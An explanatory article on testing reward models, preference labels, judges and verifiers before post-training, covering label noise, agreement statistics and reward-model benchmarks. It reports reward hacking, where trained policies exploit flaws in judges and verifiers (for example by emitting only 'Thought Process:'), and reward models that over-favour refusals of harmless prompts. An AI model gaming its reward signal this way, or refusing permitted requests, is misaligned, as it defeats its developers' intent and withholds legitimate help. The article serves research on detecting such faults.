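# Testing reward models, preference data and other training signals before a model is trained on them

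## What is a supervision signal, and why test it before training on it?

A large language model first learns to continue text. In a later stage, called post-training, developers make it useful as an assistant or an agent by rating outputs and adjusting the model so that outputs like the better ones become more probable. People cannot rate every output of a long training run, so developers need a substitute for direct human rating. A supervision signal is anything used in this training to mark some outputs as better than others. It may be a file of human votes, a second neural network, a set of instructions to another language model, or a short program. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action, in this case each possible response, a probability.

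A policy trained on a wrong signal learns the wrong thing, and may learn it very well, so researchers are interested in testing signals before any policy learns from them. The practice is new. In his post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) dates the academic literature on reward models to 2024 and notes that most of the early work focused on benchmarks and cataloguing faults.

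### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The policy produces two responses. Response 1 converts 95 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes, adds the hour to get 15:40, then adds the 35 minutes to get 16:15. Response 2 uses the same steps but makes a mistake in the last addition and gives 16:05. Unlike Response 1, it has a neat heading and wishes the user a pleasant trip.

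An annotator reads two responses to a prompt and marks Response 1 as better. The prompt, responses and mark form a preference pair, with Response 1 as the chosen response and Response 2 as the rejected one. A hurried annotator might have marked them the other way round, and the pair would look equally valid in the data file.

A reward model takes a prompt and a single response and returns a score, a number that stands in for human judgment. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model to produce the score, then training it on many preference pairs. A judge is also a language model, but it compares or grades responses in words before it gives a verdict. A developer might instruct it to choose the more accurate answer and not to favor longer ones. The developer can change these criteria by rewriting the instructions, without any training.

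A verifier decides whether an answer is correct. For the train question, it could be a short program that extracts the final time and compares it with a stored reference, "16:15". For a programming task, it could be a set of unit tests. Verifiers can also make mistakes; for example, a program that compares times character by character would reject "4:15 p.m.", even though it is the same time. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call rejecting a correct answer a false negative and accepting a wrong one a false positive.

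Many tasks have no stored answer. For these, a judge can use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria to apply one by one. A rubric for the train question might include the right arrival time, the conversion of minutes into hours, and a friendly tone. If the criteria had equal weight, Response 2 would score two out of three, even though a user who relied on it would go to the station at the wrong time.

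A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only its result. It should pass the first two steps of Response 2 and fail the third. Scoring each step matters most when two mistakes cancel out and the final time happens to be right, because a verifier that checks only the answer accepts such a response. Whether that is an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

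### From preferences to scores

Preference pairs contain only choices, while a reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is the first strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

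P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Let the reward model give Response 1 a score of 2.0 and Response 2 a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73. On this model an annotator would pick Response 1 about 73% of the time.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Here, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose Response 1 and about 1.31 if the annotator chose Response 2.

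Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2.0 and 1.0, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and this training does not make a 2.0 on the train question comparable with a 2.0 on a request for a poem. The most common test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the signal ranks the chosen response higher. It ignores the size of the difference, so scores of 1.01 and 1.00 count the same as 2.0 and 1.0, even though the first pair implies a preference probability barely above 50%. The 73% is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scored response, not the probability that the train arrives at 16:15.

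### Three ways to use a signal

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. With N = 16, the system draws sixteen responses to the train question, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one response is correct. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that it also makes it more likely that one exploits a weakness in the scorer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on human preferences supplies the reward.) The researchers draw 32 responses per prompt and note that selecting from this many moves the outputs about as far from the starting policy as reinforcement learning typically does. Best-of-N can therefore serve as a trial run that takes less compute than training.

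In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the signal scores them, and an update to the policy makes the responses that scored above some baseline more probable and the rest less so. The objective is commonly the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. A larger β penalizes that movement more. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most widely used algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead draws a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response of four gives 16:15 and the verifier assigns it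 a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier had assigned the 1 to a wrong response instead, that response would have received the +1.73. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the starting policy. Training therefore raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026)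 describe DPO as stable and efficient, but criticize it for keeping the pairs fixed while the policy's behavior changes. Because the preference labels are DPO's entire training signal, testing that signal means testing the data.

All three methods favor whatever scores high, even if it isn't good. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the signal instead of doing the task. Gupta and Joshi report one experiment in which the judge tended to approve any response that opened like reasoning. After training against that judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". Overoptimization is the point in training or selection after which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. It can happen early. Frick and colleagues saw it within 32 samples with many reward models on a set of programming problems.

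An experimenter needs a second standard to see that quality is falling. The experiment treats this standard, called the gold reward, as true, though it is often another reward model used in place of people. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), for example, uses one reward model as the gold standard and the others as imperfect substitutes. It then measures regret, the amount of gold reward a policy loses by training on a substitute.

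### Why not just train and see?

Frick and colleagues say the "ultimate test" of a reward model is whether it leads to a good language model after training. This is hard to dispute as a final test, but it has serious faults as a first one.

The most obvious reason to test a signal first is that training takes so much time and computation. Lambert reproduces the figures for Olmo 3, an openly documented language model whose larger version has 32 billion parameters. The last reinforcement learning runs took about five days, at least one of which was lost to technical failures. The team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. Finding a training recipe can take ten to a hundred times as much computation as the final runs. A team with ten candidate reward models cannot spend days of cluster time on each, improve the best one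 and start again. But it can test them all by scoring a few thousand stored pairs of responses, which requires no training run.

The result is also noisy. Lambert warns that the random seed alone can have a meaningful effect on the final model. Evaluation adds more noise. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points over repeated evaluations of the same Olmo-era models. If two reward models yield policies one point apart on that test, the difference may be due to chance.

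Even if money and noise were no obstacle, a bad policy would not show what had gone wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) made this argument. A reward can match what users want while the learning algorithm fails to optimize it, in which case testing the policy makes a good reward look bad. The test can also make a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, the policy chooses it and the reward looks perfect, because the policy reveals only the top of the ranking in that environment. If A is unavailable in deployment, the same reward leads the policy to C, the worst of the three for the user.

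With language models, a bad result has more possible causes. Pan and colleagues list the learning algorithm, data curation, the quality of baseline estimates and the sampling procedure as factors that obscure the effect of a reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that people evaluate the finished policy by human approval, the same standard the reward model learned from. If neat headings sway both annotators and evaluators, both groups will miss the wrong arrival time.

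Experiments with random rewards give evidence that a policy can improve even when its training signal is bad. Researchers rewarded a mathematics model from the Qwen family at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, it gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison, random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they did little for a Llama model or harmed it. The cause is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the competing explanations. The model may have seen the test problems in its earlier training, so that almost any further training brought out the answers, or the gains may come from quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. Under either explanation, someone who judged the signal by the policy's improvement would have approved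 a signal that contained no information about which answers were right.

An isolated test is still not enough to judge a signal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that training a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model, so a test can reject a signal that would have worked. A test can also pass a bad signal, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that the top scorer on a benchmark may still train a poor policy, particularly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Isolated tests are fast enough to run every day, so it makes sense to use them as a filter and train only on the signals that pass. When training even one policy is impractical, these tests may be the only evidence available. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards only by how closely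 their rankings of recorded behavior match the true reward's. This requires a known true reward, which most language tasks lack.

### What a test in isolation can measure

The obvious test is to measure how often the signal agrees with trusted labels on a set of responses. The labels can come from careful experts or from checking responses against a known mathematical answer. For a reward model or a judge, the result is pairwise accuracy; for a verifier, it is a false positive rate and a false negative rate.

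An error rate does not show whether a policy can exploit the errors, which can matter more than how many there are. Gupta and Joshi compare two results. In one, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a Qwen2.5-7B model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards, though a Llama model collapsed at 30%. In the other, on simple arithmetic tasks, the verifier's only planted fault was that it accepted responses containing the word "python", and the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The planted fault was exploitable because a policy can learn to write a particular word, whereas it cannot learn to trigger random errors. Resistance to flaws and exploits therefore needs separate tests. A tester can add a heading and good wishes to a wrong answer and check whether its score rises, or search for strings that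 earn a high score by themselves.

A signal can pass both kinds of test and still be a poor optimization target. Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes, but a problem is so hard that all eight responses in a GRPO group are wrong. Every reward is 0, which is also the group's mean, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. A rubric that gives nearly every response four out of five points has much the same effect. *EvoRS* (2026), a method for revising rewards while the policy trains, therefore has two separate targets: the reward should favor the intended behavior among the policy's current responses, and the scores for a single prompt should still differ enough for the policy to learn from them.

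Both depend on the policy as well as the signal, and the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak generator and 17% of those from a strong one. A test of the signal's fitness should therefore use responses from the policy that will be trained on it, or from one of similar strength.

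## How reliable are the human preference labels?

Pairwise accuracy treats the annotator's label as the right answer, but two people comparing the same responses often choose different ones. If a hurried annotator marks the worse response as better, a reward model that prefers the better response is counted as wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the labels are wrong. Researchers rarely know that directly, so they usually start from how often annotators agree with each other.

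### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of the pairs, so 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators ignored the content but still chose each option as often as they usually do. If both choose the first response half of the time, p_e is 0.5, and 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. If both choose the first response 80% of the time, p_e rises to 0.68, and the same 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22.

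*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% for an early set of summarization preferences and 73% for the data behind InstructGPT. If both options were equally common, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.52 and 0.46. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports lower values for two newer datasets with several annotators per pair, 0.268 for MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs).

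The last two values are quadratic-weighted kappas, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. MultiPref annotators can mark a response as significantly better, slightly better or tied. Quadratic weighting penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance on this scale, so two annotators with opposite strong preferences count sixteen times as much as two who are one step apart. A value of 0.268 means that the weighted disagreement was 73% of what chance would produce.

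Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, so agreement is different from accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator misses it with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73% then implies an error rate of about 16%, even though the annotators disagree on 27% of pairs. If the same neat heading misleads both annotators, their errors are not independent, and the true error rate is higher than this calculation gives.

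### The ceiling that wrong labels set

Let each label be wrong with probability e, independently of the reward model's own mistakes, and let the reward model pick the truly better response with probability a. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With e = 0.25 and a = 0.9, this gives 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A reward model that is right nine times out of ten scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. To recover the true accuracy from the measured one, rearrange the formula:

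a = (s − e) / (1 − 2e).

For a score of 70%, this is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90% again. Noise also shrinks the gap between two reward models' scores, because the true gap is multiplied by the divisor. At e = 0.25, a true gap of 10 points appears as 5, and a tester needs about four times as many pairs to detect it.

The corrected accuracy is only as reliable as the estimate of e, the fraction of labels that are wrong. A measured accuracy of 70% implies a true accuracy of 83% if e is 0.20 and 100% if e is 0.30, so a tester who is unsure which value is right learns little from the correction. A corrected accuracy above 100% means that the estimate of e is too high or that the errors aren't independent.

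Independence often fails. Write w for the reward model's true error rate and c for the share of pairs on which both the model and the label are wrong. Then, whatever the connection between the errors,

s = 1 − e − w + 2c.

In the example, w is 0.10 and independence makes c equal to 0.025. If instead all of the model's mistakes fall on mislabeled pairs, c is 0.10 and the score is 85%, ten points above the supposed ceiling. If none of them do, the score is 65%. The model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes when a pair is hard to judge, or when the model was trained on the same annotators' labels and learned their preference for headings. In the extreme case, a model that reproduces every label scores 100% but is right only 75% of the time.

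A plateau in published scores doesn't reveal the ceiling set by noisy labels either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared many scorers on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. No earlier reward model or judge in the comparison exceeded 68%. The paper's own best reward model reached 79.8%, which rules out a ceiling in the high sixties, but the result can't show how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from sharing more of the voters' habits.

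### Mistakes and honest disagreement

All of this assumes that each pair has a right answer. Suppose 60% of users prefer the shorter of two good explanations. A reward model that scores the shorter one higher agrees with a randomly chosen user 60% of the time, and no single ranking can do better, even though no user has made a mistake.

The remedy for inconsistent labels depends on whether annotators are making mistakes or have different preferences. If each annotator independently makes a mistake 25% of the time, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate to about 16%. But when preferences are split, say 60% to 40%, a vote makes the label look cleaner by discarding the preference of 40% of users.

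Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree, using the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose public versions had contained only combined labels. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, and prompts open to more than one interpretation in 20% and 22%. Factual errors or broken output in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14%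 and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and should not be treated as noise.

This is suggestive, but the researchers inferred the causes from reading the pairs, and their agreement with each other on the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6. Almost any two chatbot responses differ in length, so the researchers could cite verbosity as the cause even when an annotator had only skimmed the responses.

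Repeated judgments by the same person better distinguish taste from error, because only taste should recur. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used Community Alignment, a dataset that identifies its annotators, to estimate how much the effect of each response feature on preferences varied between annotators. The effect of using paragraphs rather than bulleted lists varied by far the most. Annotators overall preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This supports Zhang and colleagues on style, though it doesn't show what share of all disagreement is taste.

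There is also evidence that some labels are simply wrong, especially where an answer can be checked. Liu and colleagues measured how often different annotation methods reproduced a set of carefully verified "gold" labels.

| Method of annotation | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
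| The same, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

On objective pairs, people without tools missed the gold label almost one time in five. Searching the web or running the code can settle many of these cases, so better checking is more useful than more opinions. The 93% needs some caution because the examples in the prompt came from the same gold set, and part of the improvement may be closer imitation of its annotators.

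Standard reward models don't separate pairs that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing gets 0.5. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on MultiPref got 0.458 when they treated a small score difference as a sign of divisiveness. They then trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response's score, so that it could represent people's different opinions of the same response. It got 0.615. The two models had almost the same pairwise accuracy, 66.3% and 66.4%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

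With a widely used prompt, a model judge also declared a winner about as often on MultiPref's diverging pairs, where annotators disagreed (73.8%), as on its high-agreement pairs (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend removing divisive examples from general benchmarks. That makes the score easier to interpret, but the removed pairs would still be useful as a separate test of whether a signal can detect when a pair has no clear winner.

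### Comparing datasets without training a policy

Few datasets come with several labels per pair, so developers often have to compare datasets in other ways. Shen and colleagues propose measures of scale, noise and information that require training reward models but not a policy. They applied these measures to four public datasets, using base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

To measure the effect of dataset size, they trained on growing fractions of each dataset and recorded the gain from each doubling. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of about 30,000 pairs, gained the most, 2.4–4.7% per doubling, and needed at least half of its pairs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. HH-RLHF, a much larger set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, needed only 10–25% of its pairs, which suggests that many of them are redundant. These figures are for held-out pairs from the same dataset.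 On an outside benchmark, more data often didn't help and sometimes lowered the score.

The noise test swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs. Shen and colleagues report that performance held up until they had flipped 30–40% of labels. The noise formula helps explain why. If annotators prefer a response with probability q and a share p of the labels is flipped at random, the training data show a preference of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which stays on the same side of 50% as q for any p below 0.5. With 30% flipped, the 73% preference from the train example becomes 59%, and the Bradley-Terry score difference falls from 1.0 to 0.37. Consistent with this, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the noise increased.

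With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. This measure makes them look more robust than they are, because chance accuracy is 50%. A model that fell from 70% accuracy to guessing would still have kept 71% of its best accuracy. Random flips are also a mild kind of error because, like the reversed rewards in the verifier experiments, they contain no pattern for a model to learn.

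Label noise can lower a reward model's calibration error, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from how often its predictions come true. Shen and colleagues sort the predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps. For UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, 30% noise lowered the error from 0.183 to 0.086. A lower error doesn't necessarily mean a more useful reward model, because a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have no calibration error on this test but would be useless as a training signal.

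To estimate how much information each preference pair carries, one study measured the similarity of its two responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training on dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model, compared with training on a random sample of the same size, but made little difference for models of a billion parameters or more. Measuring similarity is therefore an easy way to find pairs whose responses barely differ, but a weak guide to how useful the other pairs will be.

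### What the labelers reward

A developer also needs to know what a dataset's labels favor. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to write principles that would explain the recorded choices, and AI annotators then test those principles. Movva and colleagues instead subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network rebuilds each difference from a few features, about four out of 32. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model checks the description on 300 further pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

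The first part of the analysis needs no labels, so a team can run it before paying for any. It shows which preferences a dataset can measure, since annotators can't express a preference about something that is the same in every response. Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, and the responses differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in what they recommended.

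The preference datasets contradict each other. Jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points on Arena, while complying with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly pool such datasets to train one reward model, which is then trained on conflicting preferences.

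The Arena result shows a kind of fault that agreement statistics cannot detect. Voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe answers over correct refusals, so the labels were consistent and matched what the voters wanted, and were wrong only for a developer who wants a safe model. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this contrast was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts. Random guessing would score 25% on the safety part.

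The method finds correlations, which can mislead. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate. The researchers read the pairs and concluded that this was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject where it is relevant. The features also capture only about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieves, and the analysis excludes questions with objectively correct answers.

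Because a label has only two possible values, a judge can also match it by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' written critiques with those of human annotators. Even with state-of-the-art judges, 20–30% of the verdicts that matched the human label came with a flawed critique. For example, one judge correctly preferred an account of the French Revolution, but it did so for the account's structure and called both accounts factually correct. The human annotator had rejected the other account for its historical errors. The percentage depends on another language model's comparison of critiques, which the researchers validated on only 49 examples. A judge may also have a good reason that the annotator didn't write down. Even so, a judge's agreement with the labels clearly overstates how often it has found the fault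 that decided them.

### Filtering forty million pairs

Liu and colleagues built their reward models from existing data, collecting 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million after cleaning. Over 99% of the collected pairs had prompts or responses written by language models.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. Annotators verified a small share of them under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models as aids but making the final judgment themselves. A reward model trained on the growing dataset was then tested against these human labels. Where it failed, the system retrieved similar unverified pairs, and language models labeled them with human-labeled examples in the prompt. This cycle ran eight times.

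The second stage used no new human labels. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair stayed. Otherwise, language models decided. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. The filter kept a pair if its label agreed with this second model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

Liu and colleagues tested curation on an earlier version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting dataset did not improve the average benchmark score, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising it. With about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the total, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Flipping the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back helped further, and in the final version this raised the average over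 seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. These scores could be inflated if the training data contained test prompts, which Liu and colleagues tried to prevent by removing pairs that shared a 13-word sequence with a test prompt.

Human labels improved the reward model most when annotators had help. In a controlled comparison, the starting reward model averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 74.2 when they used the full protocol with tools. The three groups of annotated pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to the method, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be real. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. Annotation took fewer than 20 trained annotators about nine months and cost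 an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

The reward models of Shen and colleagues tolerated many flipped labels, but uncurated data helped little. The likely reason for the difference is that random flips partly cancel out, while the faults of the 40 pooled datasets each bias a reward model in some direction. Liu and colleagues mention early trials in which mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format, though they didn't study this in detail.

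Their filter treats every label that contradicts the reward model alike, whether it is a mistake or records what a minority of people prefer. The average score doesn't show this problem. Annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may miss minority preferences and that they haven't verified the discarded pool. If a flipped label recorded a real minority preference, the flip taught the reward model the opposite of what that person wanted.

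## How do the shared benchmarks for reward models work?

A shared benchmark lets developers compare reward models by giving them all the same test. Before 2024, developers mostly tested on held-out pairs from older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that accuracy on those pairs had a ceiling of 60–70% because annotators disagreed so often. Some newer datasets had no test set. For their own benchmark, also called RewardBench and released in March 2024, they looked for pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a false statement in the other, so that a good reward model could get every pair right.

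### RewardBench: pairs in four categories

RewardBench has 2,985 items. Each is a preference pair, and the benchmark measures pairwise accuracy, so guessing gets 50%.

The Chat category (358 items) mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Chat Hard (456) has closer pairs, many of them from LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool model judges. In a typical LLMBar pair, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt. In most of the 740 Safety items, the reward model should score a refusal above a harmful answer. But 250 of the Safety items have harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds, and there it should score the answer above the refusal. Reasoning (1,431) has 984 pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug, which often differ by only one or two tokens (words or word fragments). The other 447 items pair a human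 solution to a mathematics problem with a model's wrong one.

The overall score is the average of the category scores, and code and mathematics have equal weight within Reasoning. As a result, one Chat item counts about five and a half times as much as one coding item. The original score also included older preference test sets at half weight. The best model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 in the four categories and 74.3 on the older sets, which gives (363.2 + 37.15) / 4.5 = 89.0. Without the older sets, its score is 90.8. Later papers often quote the four-category score, so a reader who compares it with the first paper's 89.0 would mistake the change in formula for progress.

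The results for individual subsets are more informative than the average. Starling-RM-34B got 91% of LLMBar's ordinary comparisons right, but only 31% of those in which the rejected response answered a similar prompt. That is well below chance, so it often chose a good response that answered the wrong prompt. Two other models had opposite faults on safety. UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal in only 18% of the dangerous items, but was right on 95% of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was right on 93% of the dangerous items, but only 42% of the harmless ones. Their averages alone would not show which of them favors refusals too much.

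Even when there is a clear reason to prefer one response, a reward model may choose it for a different reason. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the chosen solutions and models wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model could score well by favoring human writing, without finding any mistakes.

### RMB: one winner against several losers

Best-of-N sampling requires the reward model to find the best of many responses, whereas a preference pair tests only one comparison. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes lists as well as pairs. Each list has a prompt, one winning response and at least two losing ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. RMB contains 3,786 lists and more than 17,000 pairs. Its prompts come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and cover 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12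 for harmlessness.

GPT-4 labeled the pairs. For each prompt, it listed up to five features that a good response should have, then scored each response from 1 to 5 by how many it had. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 or more, to keep the benchmark difficult. When three people compared a sample of the pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

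On average, accuracy was 17.5 points lower on the lists than on the pairs. The gap was sometimes much larger. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.1% of the pairs right but only 29.9% of the lists.

Most of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a reward model ranks the better response higher 90% of the time, and a list has one winner and three losers. If its errors are independent, it ranks the winner above all three with probability

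0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. Without independence, the result can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the reward model fails all three comparisons on the same tenth of the prompts, and 70% if it never fails two comparisons on the same prompt.

Errors usually overlap because all three comparisons involve the same right response. If the reward model scores that response too low, it will probably rank several wrong ones above it. A random scorer, for example, puts the right response first among four 25% of the time, whereas it would do so only 12.5% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 78% on lists of four.

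Lists also show the differences between good reward models more clearly than pairs do. If getting a list right takes three correct comparisons and errors are independent, models with pairwise accuracies of 90% and 95% get 73% and 86% of lists right, so the gap grows from 5 points to 13.

RMB ranks reward models quite differently from RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with 27 billion parameters that led RewardBench in October 2024 with a score of 93.8. On RMB it came 14th of 19. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.5 on RewardBench and came sixth on RMB. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts, labels and format, so it isn't clear which difference changed the rankings. GPT-4o came first on RMB, which could partly reflect tendencies it shares with the closely related model that labeled the data.

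Zhou and colleagues also report that, among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.57, which they interpret as a trade-off between the two goals. The correlation may come partly from looking only at the top ten. A reward model that scores poorly on one goal can reach the top ten only by scoring well on the other, so a negative correlation can appear there even if none exists among reward models in general.

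### RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

The 2025 successor to RewardBench uses lists of responses throughout. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of these, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing picks the right response 25% of the time.

About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* are unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, collected through WildChat. Earlier benchmarks often took their prompts from tests that developers also use to evaluate finished policies. This overlap may make a benchmark seem to predict a policy's quality better than it does. *RewardBench 2* compared its prompts with twenty widely used tests to exclude any overlap.

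The researchers collected responses from 20 models, partly because reward models slightly favor text from the model they are built on. The researchers confirmed this on 977 prompts. If all the responses came from one model family, comparisons between reward models built on different families would be unfair.

| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | Agreement of two language models |
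| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an added constraint | Break the constraint | Program, then people |
| Math | 183 | Correct | Incorrect | Majority vote, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, at least in part | Comply | Language model with rubrics, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer an altered prompt | People, for the method only |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Invalid answers | People |

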